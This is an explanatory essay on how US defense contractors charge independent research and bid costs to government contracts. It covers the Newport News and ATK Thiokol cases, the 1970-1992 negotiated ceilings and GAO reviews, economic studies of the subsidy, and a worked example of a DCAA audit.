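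The case against General Dynamics failed because DCAA had mistaken the contract for an ordinary fixed-price one and the prosecutors had relied on its reading. Weld concluded that prosecutors should interview the people who negotiated an unusual contract before seeking an indictment. He also suggested that contracts specify which work, if any, a company may charge to research and bid accounts. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported General Dynamics' allegation that DCAA had been negligent and had assigned auditors without enough expertise or training.

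### Tankers charged to the Navy

Newport News Shipbuilding builds and refuels nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. In the 1990s the Navy provided 85 to 99 percent of its revenue, mostly under contracts that paid its actual costs. The company wanted to return to commercial shipbuilding, so it designed a double-hulled oil tanker called the Double Eagle.

In October 1994 the shipbuilder agreed to build four of the tankers for affiliates of Eletson, a Greek shipping company, at $36 million each. An internal spreadsheet put its cost at about $59 million per ship if it built six, or about $38 million if it achieved every saving it could think of. A year later it sold five tankers of a different design to Van Ommeren Shipping for $42.9 million each.

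Newport News charged most of the design work to IR&D, both before and after it signed the contracts. Ellis found signs of this in the company's budgets. An early estimate for the first Eletson ship included 120,000 hours of engineering, but a budget from May 1995 included only 10,000. For the Van Ommeren tankers, a manager estimated that the redesign would take more than 86,000 engineering hours. The budget included 10,000 hours for the first ship, with a note that the detailed design would be charged to IR&D.

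According to the government, the company charged 1.64 million design and engineering hours to IR&D and about 217,000, or 12 percent of the total, to the tanker contracts. The IR&D charges came to roughly $74 million, most of which the Navy paid through overhead.

The company said it was designing a class of tankers for many possible buyers. If a customer wanted a change that would not help sell the tanker to others, the company charged the work to that customer's ships. The government replied that no independent class design existed and that the company had used the idea to move costs off contracts that were losing money.

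Ellis ruled that most of the charges were improper even if the class design was real. He held that once a company signs a contract, any work it needs to do to perform that contract stops being IR&D, even if the contract does not mention the work and other customers will benefit from it. For example, a shipbuilder designing a radio antenna for a class of ships can charge the work to IR&D until it sells a ship that will carry the antenna. After that, it has to charge the contract for any further design work that goes into the ship.

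He argued mainly from the wording of the rule, which excludes work required "in the performance of" a contract. He read that phrase as broader than "by" a contract. He also thought a narrower test would be easy to evade, because a company and its customer could list the finished ships in their contract and leave out the design work, and the government would then pay for the design. Newport News had signed four contracts with four Eletson affiliates for four ships, and under one of its arguments, the use of separate contracts could by itself have turned shared design work into IR&D.

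The wording argument seems weak to me as a matter of ordinary English, but the argument about evasion does not depend on it.

The judge did not need the broad test to decide most of this case, because both sets of contracts required the company to "design, construct, equip and complete" the tankers. He doubted that most of the charges would have survived even a test limited to explicit requirements.

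Some of the $74 million could still have been proper IR&D charges. Design work before October 31, 1994, when the company signed the Eletson contracts, could count as IR&D because the earlier letter of intent didn't require anyone to build a ship. The company also spent more than $2 million on finishing the designs after it decided to leave the tanker business in 1998, and the two sides disagreed about whether the ships still needed that work. Ellis left these amounts for trial.

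### When a wrong label becomes a false claim

If a contractor mislabels a cost by mistake, the government can refuse to pay it or ask for the money back. If the contractor does it knowingly, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss, plus penalties. A contractor acts "knowingly" under the act if it knows that its claim is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards the truth. The government does not have to prove that the contractor intended to defraud anyone.

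The Justice Department sued Newport News under this act in February 2003. The department put the improper charges at more than $72 million and alleged that senior staff and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had warned the company in 1995 (*United States Files Suit Against Newport News Shipbuilding for Alleged Fraud*, 2003).

The company gave a different account of Andersen's advice. William Keevan, the Andersen partner it had hired, testified that he had approved its approach. He said he had concluded that the design work was not in the contract's statement of work or included in its price, and that the company did not have to deliver it to the customer. But he never put his advice in writing. In an outline for the meeting, his firm called the approach "theoretically appropriate", subject to disclosure, and noted that the word "design" in the Eletson contract supported the government's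 position.

The company also said it had told the government what it was doing. Its best early evidence was a November 1994 letter in which it said it would keep using a single IR&D account for the project. It had sent the letter to a Navy research center rather than to DCAA, and the letter did not clearly refer to the contracts the company had signed a month before. When DCAA's auditors met the company in July 1997, they were still asking basic questions about the tankers.

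Ellis thought the long dispute over the rule made it harder to show that the company had known its claims were false. But he reasoned that the more doubtful a company's reading of a rule, the more its silence about that reading suggests recklessness, and he sent the question to trial.

In August 2003, a month after Ellis ruled from the bench, Newport News settled before trial for $60 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Northrop Grumman to Pay $80 Million for Overcharging the U.S* (2003). Northrop Grumman had bought the shipbuilder in 2001, and the other $20 million settled an unrelated case about target drones. The $60 million was less than the disputed charges and far below the $216 million that tripling a $72 million loss would have produced. Both sides had reason to compromise, because the government still had to prove what the company knew, and Ellis had already dismissed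 the part of the case about claims the Navy had paid before December 15, 1995.

Private individuals can also sue under the False Claims Act on the government's behalf, and they receive 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joins the case. This matters for research costs because an engineer may know which contract a task was for even when the timesheets do not show it.

Two earlier suits of this kind concerned the same phrase. In one, Martin Marietta was accused of underbidding for a Navy contract to build a target missile and then charging six of the required tasks to IR&D. The company argued that the tasks might also help with future contracts. The court rejected this argument in 1995 because research almost always has some other use. In the other, TRW had agreed with a partner to prepare a proposal for a satellite telephone network. The U.S. District Court for the Central District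 of California, which complained of having to enter "such a linguistic morass", held that TRW could not charge the work as a bid cost because the agreement required it.

### A rocket motor for Mitsubishi

ATK Thiokol makes solid rocket motors, including the Castor IVA-XL, which straps onto a launch vehicle to give it more thrust. In the mid-1990s the company decided to change the motor's thrust pattern to suit more launch vehicles, replace a nozzle material that its supplier had stopped making, and test-fire the modified motor.

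Mitsubishi Heavy Industries wanted ATK's motor for a Japanese launch vehicle. It agreed to pay about $5 million to adapt the motor to that vehicle but refused to pay for improvements that would also help ATK sell the motor to others. ATK charged the adaptation to the Mitsubishi contract and the improvements to its indirect costs, which it spread over all its contracts, including those with the government.

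ATK had its own reason to prefer reimbursement as an indirect cost. When a customer funds research, the company may lose the right to keep competitors from using the results. Judge Braden explained in the trial court's 2005 opinion in *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States* that the company keeps control of the work if the government reimburses it as an indirect cost.

In March 1999 a Pentagon contracting officer moved to disallow about $3.15 million for the upgrade. The officer reasoned that ATK could not deliver the motors to Mitsubishi without upgrading them, so the Mitsubishi contract required the work. The officer also rejected $5 million of production equipment costs, which came under other accounting standards. Braden ruled for ATK on both, and the government appealed the upgrade ruling to the Federal Circuit.

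Bryson, writing for the appeals court in 2010, found the rule's wording ambiguous. He also thought its history proved little, because the Pentagon committee had rejected both industry's narrower wording and the Comptroller General's broader wording. Ellis had relied on the rejection of industry's wording when he interpreted the rule. He had discussed the Comptroller General's proposal, and the Pentagon's opposition to it, only when he considered what Newport News knew.

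Bryson relied instead on the rule for bid and proposal costs, which uses the same phrase. Under an official interpretation of another standard, CAS 402, a company charges the cost of a proposal to a contract if the contract specifically requires the proposal, and otherwise treats it as an indirect cost. Bryson saw no reason to give identical words a different meaning for IR&D, so he held that a contract "requires" research only if it specifically requires it. ATK won because the Mitsubishi contract did not specifically require the research.

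The government had warned that this test would let contractors "game the system" by shifting the costs of commercial contracts to taxpayers. Bryson answered that the government's test would charge a new product's entire development cost to its first buyer. Either that buyer would pay far more than its share, or the company would lose money on the sale.

His answer is persuasive when a company really expects more customers. ATK had named 30 potential buyers in an export application, and ten attended a test firing in April 1999. By July 2004, however, ATK had sold the upgraded motor only to Mitsubishi, a foreign customer, and the government had paid part of the cost of the upgrade.

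### Choosing between the two tests

In *Design Effort Explicitly Excluded From Commercial Contract Work Qualified As IR&D* (2005), the law firm Crowell & Moring compared the Newport News ruling with Braden's and offered them as proof that "bad facts make bad law". The facts explain much of the difference. Newport News had promised in writing to design its tankers, so it would probably have lost most of its case under Bryson's test too. ATK would probably have lost under Ellis's test, at least for the work it did after it had a binding contract with Mitsubishi.

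ATK had also been more open. In April 1997, before it began the upgrade, it sent its contracting officer a proposed agreement on how to account for the work, which promised that no contract's statement of work would call for the upgrade. Officials had reviewed ATK's general accounting practice several times between 1990 and 1997 and found that it complied with the standards.

Yet that promise also illustrates what worried Ellis. ATK knew that the wording of its contract would affect who paid for the upgrade, and it could arrange the wording with a customer that had no reason to object. Bryson's test still leaves some protection against abuse, since a company must classify similar costs consistently and the costs must be reasonable. ATK's own practice also required it to charge work directly to a contract if it foresaw no benefit to any other contract. But that last safeguard depends on a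 sales forecast, which an auditor will struggle to disprove.

Bryson's test is easier to check, because an auditor can read the contract and see whether it calls for the work. Under Ellis's test, the auditor has to work out what engineering a product needed and when the company did it, which may take an expert. The drawback of Bryson's test is that the company helps write the contract the auditor relies on.

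DCAA's 2023 guidance is closer to Ellis, since it also excludes work needed to perform a contract but not mentioned in it. Auditors who follow it may question costs that the Federal Circuit would allow. A contractor can challenge the contracting officer's decision before a board of contract appeals or in the Court of Federal Claims. Appeals from both go to the Federal Circuit, where Bryson's reading is binding.

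District courts hear False Claims Act suits, and they do not have to follow the Federal Circuit. A district judge could still adopt Ellis's test and find that a company had mislabelled its research. The government would then have to show that the company acted at least recklessly, which would be difficult if the company had openly followed a federal appeals court's interpretation.

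## Negotiated ceilings and technical grading, 1970 to 1992

Between 1970 and 1992, Congress required the Pentagon to negotiate a ceiling on each large contractor's IR&D and bid costs. It wanted government engineers to assess the research plans first, so the Pentagon tried to judge the research as well as the accounts. Because of the ceiling, a large contractor could classify all its research correctly and still fail to recover the Pentagon's full share of the cost.

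### The 1970 law

Major contractors' spending on IR&D and bids grew from $625 million in 1963 to $1,157 million in 1968, and the Pentagon's share grew from $325 million to $609 million. These figures come from GAO's *Contractors' Independent Research And Development Program*, which two congressional subcommittees requested in 1973. GAO traced the concern about this spending to a lack of competition. A company that has to compete on price can't spend too freely on research, but many weapons makers worked under cost-based contracts and had no competitors, so the Pentagon needed another way to limit their spending.

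For fiscal year 1970, Congress limited payments for contractors' independent research and development to 93 percent of the planned amount. It also barred payment for projects without "a direct and apparent relation" to a specific military function, as quoted in GovCWiki's *Independent Research & Development (IR&D) and Bid & Proposal (B&P) Costs*. In October 1970, section 203 of Public Law 91-441 replaced the percentage limit with three requirements.

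- The Secretary of Defense had to determine that the work had a potential relationship to a military function or operation.
- The Pentagon had to negotiate an advance agreement, with a dollar ceiling, with every company that had received more than $2 million from it for such costs in the previous year.
- The company had to submit a research plan, and the Pentagon had to evaluate it technically and base the IR&D ceiling on it.

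The Pentagon had already negotiated IR&D ceilings with some contractors, but it had generally left bid costs unlimited, which gave companies a reason to label research as bid work. The new law put ceilings on both. GAO later considered removing the ceiling on bid costs but decided that nobody could enforce the boundary between research and bid work, because the same engineers did both and their records did not let an auditor separate the two. The Pentagon let a company exceed one ceiling if it stayed below the other by the same amount.

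For companies below the $2 million threshold, a formula based on past costs and sales set the ceiling. It generally limited a year's allowable costs to 120 percent of the average for the two highest of the previous three years. Young, fast-growing companies complained that the limit hindered them.

### How negotiators set a ceiling

Negotiators told GAO that they based each ceiling on the previous year's ceiling, the company's past and projected sales to the Pentagon, and the share of the ceiling that the Pentagon would pay. They also considered the projects' military relevance and technical quality.

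Suppose the radar company's unit plans $25 million of IR&D and agrees to a ceiling of $20 million. The company spreads only the $20 million over the unit's contracts, so the Navy contract, which accounts for 60 percent of the unit's cost, is charged $12 million instead of $15 million. The company absorbs the other $5 million. If it decides in June to spend $30 million in total, the Navy still pays $12 million.

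GAO's figures for major contractors show how much the government accepted for allocation to contracts, and how much of that the Pentagon bore.

| Year | IR&D and bid costs incurred ($ million) | Accepted by the government ($ million) | Borne by the Pentagon ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 1,157 | 946 | 609 |
| 1970 | 1,166 | 995 | 654 |
| 1971 | 1,130 | 957 | 619 |
| 1972 | 1,405 | 1,157 | 698 |
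| 1973 | 1,578 | 1,297 | 787 |

Spending kept growing under the ceilings. About $55 million of the 1973 total was overhead that a new accounting rule had moved into the research and bid accounts. Excluding that overhead, spending still rose about 35 percent from 1971 to 1973, while the Pentagon's purchases from these companies rose 7 percent and prices in general rose about 9 percent.

A ceiling also changes a company's incentive to misreport. Newport News gained by classifying contract work as research. A company already over its ceiling gains nothing that year from reporting more research, but it may recover the cost by classifying the research as something else. GAO (1992) found that some contractors had improperly classified IR&D and bid costs as manufacturing and production engineering. An auditor therefore has to know how a company is paid before deciding whether to look for overstated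 or hidden research.

### The test of military relationship

Technical managers in the military services decided whether each IR&D project had a potential relationship to a military function, using written opinions from the engineers who reviewed it. If a project seemed irrelevant to one service, the manager could ask the others.

GAO found that the test had no effect on what the Pentagon paid. One reason was that the Pentagon does so many things that almost any project could qualify. The other was that the Pentagon reduced its payment only if the amount charged to its contracts exceeded the total cost of the projects that passed.

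In the radar unit without a ceiling, the Navy and Army contracts bear 80 percent of the $25 million research pool, or $20 million. If the unit spends $4 million on an unrelated project, it still has $21 million of related research, so the charge to the Pentagon stays at $20 million. The company would lose money only if it spent more than $5 million on unrelated work. Major contractors as a group could have spent an even larger share on unrelated work without losing money in 1973, when the Pentagon bore only half of their research and bid costs.

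NASA accepted the Pentagon's advance agreements but had no relevance test of its own. It suspected that the Pentagon's test still led contractors to slant their research toward military work to be safe. In 1974 an interagency committee worried that the test kept defense companies away from problems such as energy shortages and pollution. Neither NASA nor the committee had a measure of the effect, but it is plausible that a company would avoid a project that might fail the test, even if failure would probably have cost it nothing.

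### How engineers graded the plans

Each contractor with an advance agreement sent the government a brochure explaining the problem each project addressed, the approach for the coming year and the progress made in the past year. Government engineers reviewed the brochures annually. At least once every three years, they also visited the company to discuss selected projects with the people doing them. The reviewers filled in rating forms, and a technical manager combined the project ratings into one grade for the contractor.

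The Air Force alone made more than 11,000 project evaluations in 1973 and estimated that they took 24.5 staff years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about four and a half hours per evaluation.

Many of the reviewers knew little about the work. GAO examined 1,526 evaluation forms from a Navy office, covering 445 projects, on which reviewers had rated their own qualifications. Reviewers called themselves minimally qualified in 15 percent of the evaluations and claimed only general knowledge or past experience in 46 percent. They knew of current work on similar projects in 12 percent. Reviewers also complained that they could not compare one company's research with another's because they did not see every company's work in their field.

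In October 1974 the Pentagon told the services that the evaluations must have "meaningful and traceable effects" on the ceilings. GAO searched the negotiation files and could not find how many dollars a good or bad grade was worth. It concluded that the evaluation was "a negligible factor" in the final agreement. Negotiators could calculate with last year's ceiling and next year's sales, but they had no rule for converting a grade into money.

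The Pentagon estimated that it spent about $2.1 million a year administering the system, including $1.9 million on technical evaluation. Its staff had guessed at these figures, and GAO could not audit them. If they were roughly right, administration cost about 0.3 percent of what the government paid for research and bids in 1973.

Contractors also had administrative costs. In its partial report of August 1974, GAO described one company that spent $500,000 to $750,000 a year on them and blamed the 1970 law for about two-thirds. Another spent more than $1 million but did not think the law had made much difference. The companies could charge some of these costs to the government as overhead.

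The grades were a poor use of this effort, but the visits had some value. The Pentagon said they let its engineers check that the written plan described the work accurately. An engineer who talks to a researcher in the laboratory can discover that a project barely exists, even if the engineer cannot judge its quality. GAO recommended less structured reviews, with longer discussions in areas where the government and the company shared an interest. It also suggested that the Pentagon stop giving negotiators precise scores until it had matched reviewers better to projects.

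### The search for benefits

Senator William Proxmire proposed halving the funds for IR&D and bids, then withdrew the proposal in return for a GAO investigation. He and Senator Thomas McIntyre sent GAO 22 questions, including what each of the 25 largest contractors had developed with the money.

GAO tried to trace IR&D projects from 1968 forward at four contractors, but the companies had renamed, merged and split projects, and many projects had never been meant to produce a particular product. GAO found it easier to work backward from recent proposals and contracts. At one company, it confirmed that the Pentagon's systems had used IR&D, but this could not establish the value of the whole program.

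The staff then classified more than 400 projects from 1972 and 1973, worth over $60 million, by their business purpose. About 80 percent related directly to an existing or new product or a known need. The rest were basic research, new concepts or work that might lead to business later. This is decent evidence that the companies had business reasons for their projects, but several Pentagon reviewers thought industry would have funded some of the work without help.

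GAO also obtained a special analysis of Project Hindsight, a Pentagon study of the research behind 20 weapon systems. IR&D had provided the original funding for 40 of the study's 698 technical advances, or 5.7 percent, but only about 2 percent of the money. The study started from successful advances, so this apparently good return leaves out the cost of IR&D projects that led nowhere.

GAO sent 14 alternative funding methods to experts in government, industry and universities. Ten of the 19 respondents explicitly preferred the existing system, and many said they could not compare methods without knowing what the payments were supposed to achieve. GAO agreed that this was the underlying problem and asked Congress to state what the payments were for, how large they should be and how much control the government should have.

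### Critical technologies and the end of the ceilings

In 1990, Congress told the Pentagon to encourage research in several areas, including the environment, technologies with both military and civilian uses, and "critical technologies", which the Pentagon considered essential to keeping American weapons superior. Congress also dropped the requirement that research have a military relationship and required instead that it be of potential interest to the Pentagon.

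GAO's *Investment in Critical Technologies* (1992) surveyed 121 defense contractors on how their spending fit these aims. The 92 that answered accounted for over 80 percent of the program's dollars. They reported spending $6.1 billion on IR&D and bids in fiscal year 1990, including $2.9 billion toward goals in the Pentagon's critical technologies plan.

Jet engines and other air-breathing propulsion accounted for 18 percent of the $2.9 billion, and semiconductor materials for 12 percent. Biotechnology, superconductivity and pulsed power each received less than 1 percent. About 69 percent of the companies' total effort, including work outside the critical technologies, was near-term development.

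GAO did not verify the answers. The questionnaire asked for approximate estimates, and each company decided which of its projects served the Pentagon's goals. The results are therefore more useful for describing the research roughly than for measuring compliance. They also do not show that the new law had redirected research. About 61 percent of respondents expected the law to have little or no effect on their critical-technology work, and 68 percent expected the same for environmental work.

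GAO wanted the Pentagon to collect this information routinely. The Pentagon refused, saying it would burden contractors unnecessarily. GAO replied that the companies already knew the plan and had answered the questionnaire readily.

Industry wanted the ceilings removed. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Maintaining Technological Leadership* argued that companies should be able to charge government contracts with their full share of actual costs. Congress accepted this in section 802 of the defense authorization act for fiscal years 1992 and 1993, Public Law 102-190. Lawmakers expected defense budgets to shrink and hoped that fuller payment would lead companies to do more research of their own. They also wanted to save the cost of negotiations and unnecessary technical reviews.

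The requirement for advance agreements ended with each contractor's first fiscal year starting on or after October 1, 1992. For three years, a major contractor's allowable costs could generally grow by no more than 5 percent a year, adjusted for inflation. After that, the government would accept all allocable and reasonable costs, subject to the test of potential interest.

GAO's *Government Contracting* (1992) reported that an industry association expected removing the ceilings to add about $100 million in costs, while the Pentagon expected it to add about $1 billion a year by 1996. Older data support the Pentagon's estimate. *Government Subsidies to Private Military R&D Investment* (Lichtenberg 1988) used DCAA figures showing that contractors spent $7.4 billion on IR&D and bids in 1986, of which the government accepted $5.3 billion. If the Pentagon had borne its usual two-thirds of the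 remaining $2.1 billion, it would have paid about $1.4 billion more. The industry's estimate could be right only if the ceilings had moved much closer to actual spending by 1992.

GAO doubted that administration would become much cheaper, because officials still had to judge whether costs were reasonable and contractors still had to describe their projects. The Pentagon had already limited the descriptions, some of which had run to more than 30 pages, to five pages.

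GAO was more worried about losing the spending figures. The 1970 law had required an annual report on major contractors' costs. The new law did not mention one, and DCAA, which had access to the accounts, had told the Pentagon that it would stop preparing it. Congress was about to test whether full payment increased research, but without the report it would lack the figures to judge the result. It would also be unable to see any shift in spending from research to bids, which Pentagon officials thought likely because bids pay off sooner.

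The Pentagon agreed with GAO and told DCAA to resume the report, starting with fiscal year 1992. Congress had also asked its Office of Technology Assessment to study the effect of the change by December 1995, but closed the office that September.

### Whether payment changes what companies do

Before the ceilings ended, people close to the program disagreed about whether companies would then spend more on research. GAO cited a 1989 study by RAND, a research institute, that concluded companies would do more research if the government paid more of the cost. Pentagon officials expected no substantial change. Industry representatives also doubted that spending would rise, although their association had argued for full recovery of research costs.

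Lichtenberg tried to measure how much the government paid toward an extra dollar of research. Almost every company spent above its ceiling, so the government seemed to pay nothing toward that dollar immediately. But a company could recover part of it later if negotiators considered past spending when they set the next ceiling.

He tested this with DCAA's data on about 275 contractors in 1985 and 1986. His model relates this year's ceiling to last year's spending and last year's ceiling:

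log(ceiling) = constant + β × log(last year's spending) + λ × log(last year's ceiling)

For IR&D he estimated β at 0.202 and λ at 0.731. If a company permanently increases its spending by 10 percent, its ceiling rises by about 2 percent the next year. Each rise carries over into later ceilings, so the total increase approaches 10 percent × β/(1 − λ), or about 7.5 percent.

Suppose a company with the proportions in Lichtenberg's data spends $100 million on IR&D, has a ceiling of $71 million and does 69.5 percent of its business with the Pentagon. It then raises its annual spending by $10 million. In the first year it recovers nothing extra. In the second, its ceiling rises by about $1.4 million, and the Pentagon pays about $1 million of that. Eventually the ceiling is about $5.3 million higher, and the Pentagon pays about $3.7 million of that each year.

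Lichtenberg's estimate of the long-run subsidy for IR&D is 36.9 percent, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. For IR&D and bids together, it is 41.3 percent. By comparison, he cited an estimate of 7 to 8 percent for the federal research tax credit of 1981.

These figures probably overstate the incentive. A company has to wait several years for most of the money, and at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the same coefficients give a subsidy of about 27 percent for IR&D. The model also leaves out expected sales, which negotiators used to set ceilings. A company that expects more Pentagon business may both raise its research spending and receive a higher ceiling, and in the model the higher ceiling would appear to result from the spending.

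Lichtenberg said that he had estimated the subsidy, not the research it caused. To estimate the research, he would have needed to know how strongly companies respond to its price. In earlier work he had found that an extra $100 of government sales was associated with $9.30 of company-funded research, compared with $1.70 for other sales. He thought the subsidy explained part of this gap. But official statistics count IR&D as company-funded even when the Pentagon reimburses it, so some of the $9.30 was government money.

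Companies also do research to win production contracts. Rogerson (1989), in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, argued that defense purchasing has to allow economic profit on production, meaning profit beyond the normal return on capital. That profit is the prize for developing the best aircraft, for example. Rogerson used stock-market data to estimate the value of these prizes on 12 major aerospace projects and found that they were large. The method assumes that investors bid up a company's shares by roughly the extra profit they expect from a contract. The estimates do not show how much research companies did to win the prizes.

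Rogerson's *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy* (1992) extended the argument to the rules for setting profit when the Pentagon buys from a single supplier. Profit as those rules define it has several components with different economic functions, so cutting it to save money might also weaken the reward for innovation.

Large prizes strengthen the case that contractors would do much of their research without reimbursement. Lichtenberg replied that combining prizes with subsidies may cost the government less than prizes alone, because a company that bears all the risk of failure will demand a bigger prize. He also suggested that the ceilings survived partly because they let the Pentagon appear to control costs, and partly because negotiations gave officials a chance to learn about the research.

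Later studies mostly examine research that governments fund directly. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research in an industry or firm led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. *Fact of the Week* (Gawora, 2021) summarized a study of military research funding across US states that found a much smaller response of 1.1 to 1.4 percent to the same increase. Both studies suggest that public money can add to private research. But a research contract also gives a company new knowledge and trained staff, so its effect may differ from that of a partial refund on work the company chose itself.

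Belenzon and Cioaca come closer to Rogerson's question because they study how government purchases of finished products make private research more valuable. They also discuss a growing separation between research and production contracts. If the company that does the research is less likely to win the production contract, it can expect to gain less from that research, and reimbursement may matter more than it did in the 1980s.

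Comparing spending before and after the ceilings were removed is a more direct test, but a weak one with the available totals. Major contractors spent $4.97 billion on IR&D in 1986, when the ceilings were in force, and $5.57 billion in 2013, long after they were removed. Consumer prices more than doubled between those years, so real spending fell. But the definition of a major contractor had also changed, and 1986 was near the peak of a military buildup. Real spending might have fallen further if the ceilings had stayed in place.

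## How auditors check a contractor's research claim

Since the negotiated ceilings ended, how much a large contractor recovers for IR&D has depended mostly on what it spent and on whether government officials accept its figures. DCAA's auditors examine the accounts, and DCMA's engineers and other technical specialists examine the projects. The contracting officer who makes the decision usually works for DCMA too, though some contractors have one from another office, such as the Navy's Supervisor of Shipbuilding.

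One year's claim from the radar company's business unit illustrates the process. The unit does $500 million of work, including $300 million on the cost-reimbursement contract with the Navy. It has two research projects: P, on a new antenna material, and Q, on signal processing.

### Fixing the method in advance

The first check is the disclosure statement, which a contractor with enough business under the Cost Accounting Standards must file before it spends anything. On this standard form, the contractor describes how it sorts costs into direct and indirect, what pools it uses and how it divides them. The radar company states that its engineers charge their time directly to research projects and that it spreads research costs over contracts in proportion to each contract's cost.

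The company then has to follow its own description. To change a practice, it must notify the contracting officer and estimate the effect on its existing contracts, and the government generally does not pay the extra cost of a voluntary change. The company therefore has to choose its method before it knows which one will pay best. Allocating research by headcount would have moved $5 million of cost onto the Navy contract. A company that could choose after the year ended would pick headcount that year and another method the next.

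An auditor can check this part of a claim with some confidence, because it only requires comparing the statement with the books. DCAA makes this comparison when it audits compliance with particular standards, including CAS 420, and when it audits forecast and actual costs. In August 2026 it told auditors to stop planning compliance audits for the four standards that the Cost Accounting Standards Board had just repealed in whole or in part. CAS 420 was not one of them. In *DCAA Eliminates CAS 404, 408, 409, and 411 Compliance Audits*, Redstone GCI warned contractors not to expect less scrutiny, because auditors would still test whether companies follow their disclosure statements.

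### Negotiating the forecast

Next, the company forecasts its overhead rates, which contracting officers use to price new contracts. Suppose the radar unit forecasts $10 million of research for Project P and $18 million for Project Q. The total of $28 million, divided by $500 million of work, gives a rate of 5.6 percent.

The contracting officer can ask DCMA's technical specialists to review the forecast. According to GAO, they check whether the projects are of potential interest to the Pentagon, whether the work fits one of the four kinds that qualify as IR&D, whether another contract already requires any of it, and whether the amount is reasonable. In this case, an engineer notices that the budget for Project Q includes $3 million of test equipment the company already owns. The company concedes this, and the two sides agree on $25 million, or 5 percent.

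If they had failed to agree, the contracting officer could have issued recommended rates for government negotiators to use. Either way, the forecast stays in the Army's fixed price but is provisional for the Navy contract. The company bills the Navy at about 5 percent during the year, and the two sides settle the difference later. Meanwhile, DCMA's cost monitors compare actual costs with the forecast, and the contracting officer can adjust the rates if the gap grows.

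### Submitting the actual costs

The company has six months after its fiscal year ends to submit its actual costs. A senior executive has to certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the claim contains no costs that the rules expressly forbid.

The radar unit claims $26 million of research. Project Q cost $15 million, as agreed, but Project P cost $11 million because the company paid an outside laboratory for more tests than planned. The research rate rises to 5.2 percent and the Navy contract's share to $15.6 million, so the company asks for $600,000 more than it has already billed.

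At the start of an audit, DCAA auditors assess which costs in a contractor's research claim carry the most risk, and they do not test every line. A DCAA official told GAO that auditors look at the size of each cost, compare it with previous years and follow up anything questionable. They would probably do more testing on research costs that made up a large part of the G&A pool and had grown sharply since the year before.

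Comparing a contractor's reported research with the previous year's is a sensible way to use limited staff, but it detects a sudden change better than a long-standing practice. If the radar unit moved $10 million of engineering from the Army contract into research, its reported research would jump by 40 percent, and an auditor would want to know why. If it had moved $2 million every year for a decade, the comparison would show nothing unusual.

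When auditors select research costs for testing, they first check that the projects appear in the Pentagon's project database, then ask three broad questions.

- **Does the work fit the definition of IR&D?** The auditors document how the company separates research from similar work it charges directly to contracts. They also look for tasks that a contract requires, on DCAA's broad reading of that word.
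- **Is the cost allowable?** They test whether it is reasonable and allocable, and whether it includes costs deferred from an earlier year.
- **Has the company allocated it correctly?** They compare the company's method with its submission and with CAS 420. If the company has agreed to a special allocation with the government, they check that it followed the agreement.

The definition is the hardest of these to test. An auditor can recalculate an allocation from the company's own figures, but has to find out what the engineers did to tell whether a month of their work belonged to Project Q or to the Army's radar.

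### The records behind a project's cost

Everyone who works on a project records their hours against its job number. The payroll system converts the hours into wages, and the accounting system adds overhead and the cost of purchases. An auditor can trace the total in the ledger back to individual timesheets and invoices.

For Project P, the trail looks like this.

| Element of Project P | Cost ($ million) | Main records |
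|---|---|---|
| Wages | 5 | Timesheets, payroll |
| Engineering overhead, at 60 percent of wages | 3 | Overhead accounts, the wages above |
| Materials and outside tests | 3 | Purchase orders, invoices, proof of payment |
| Total | 11 | |

Some records are stronger evidence than others. An invoice comes from another company, which has no obvious reason to help the contractor misstate its research, and the auditor can compare it with the purchase order and the payment. Payroll records are good evidence that the contractor paid the engineers, but only the timesheets connect those wages to Project P. The engineers fill in the timesheets themselves, and sometimes a manager tells them which number to use.

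The contractor adds 60 cents of overhead to each dollar of wages, so $8 million of the project's $11 million depends on the timesheets. If wages are charged to the wrong job number, the overhead on them is too.

Auditors therefore try to check timesheets against other evidence. In a floor check, they visit employees at work, often without notice, ask what they are doing and compare the answer with the job number they are charging. If an engineer says she is fixing a fault in the Army's radar while charging Project Q, the auditor has a better lead than the ledger could provide. Auditors can also look for hours that were later moved from one job number to another, especially when the first job was over budget. Test reports and design documents can show whether a project produced work at about the time its costs arose.

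These checks work best soon after the work is done. Auditors doing a floor check during the year can catch an engineer using the wrong charge number, but if they start a year later, they have to rely on documents and memory.

### The reply and the decision

Suppose DCAA finds a $1 million invoice from the outside laboratory that describes the work only as "materials testing". The auditors cannot tell whether the tests were for Project P, so they question the whole amount. A questioned cost is a recommendation, and the company can agree, disagree or agree in part before the audit report is final. The report includes the company's response and DCAA's answer to it.

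The company finds test reports that match $600,000 of the invoice to the new antenna material. It can give the reports to the auditors or directly to the contracting officer, before or during negotiations over the final rates.

The contracting officer may also ask DCMA's technical specialists to review the projects. The specialists can assess how the company manages its research, interview project leaders and evaluate each project's technical information. When a company has many projects, they can examine a sample, chosen by cost and by risk to the government. DCMA officials told GAO that the samples typically cover most of the spending. That is the right priority for protecting the budget, but it makes smaller projects less likely to receive a technical review.

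The contracting officer then weighs the evidence and negotiates the final rates. In this case, the officer accepts the test reports and disallows the other $400,000. The claim for the whole year is as follows.

| Stage | Research pool ($ million) | Rate on $500 million (percent) | Charge to the Navy contract ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's forecast | 28.0 | 5.60 | 16.80 |
| Agreed forecast | 25.0 | 5.00 | 15.00 |
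| Actual costs claimed | 26.0 | 5.20 | 15.60 |
| After DCAA's recommendation | 25.0 | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| Contracting officer's decision | 25.6 | 5.12 | 15.36 |

The Navy pays $360,000 on top of what the company billed during the year. The audit saved it $240,000, its 60 percent share of the disallowed cost. If the two sides dispute the costs, a settlement can take years. DCMA officials said they have to negotiate final rates within seven years of the submission.

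### Penalties

In the example, the company loses the $400,000 but pays no penalty. Penalties apply to "expressly unallowable" costs, meaning those that a law, a regulation or the contract names as costs the government will not pay, such as lobbying and alcohol.

If the unit had included $100,000 of lobbying in Project Q, it would have charged $60,000 of that to the Navy contract. The company would lose the $60,000, pay a penalty of the same amount and owe interest on any part the Navy had already paid. The penalty doubles if the government had already told the company the cost was unallowable. The contracting officer waives the penalty if the company withdraws the claim before the audit starts, if the sum is small, or if the company has good controls and made an honest mistake.

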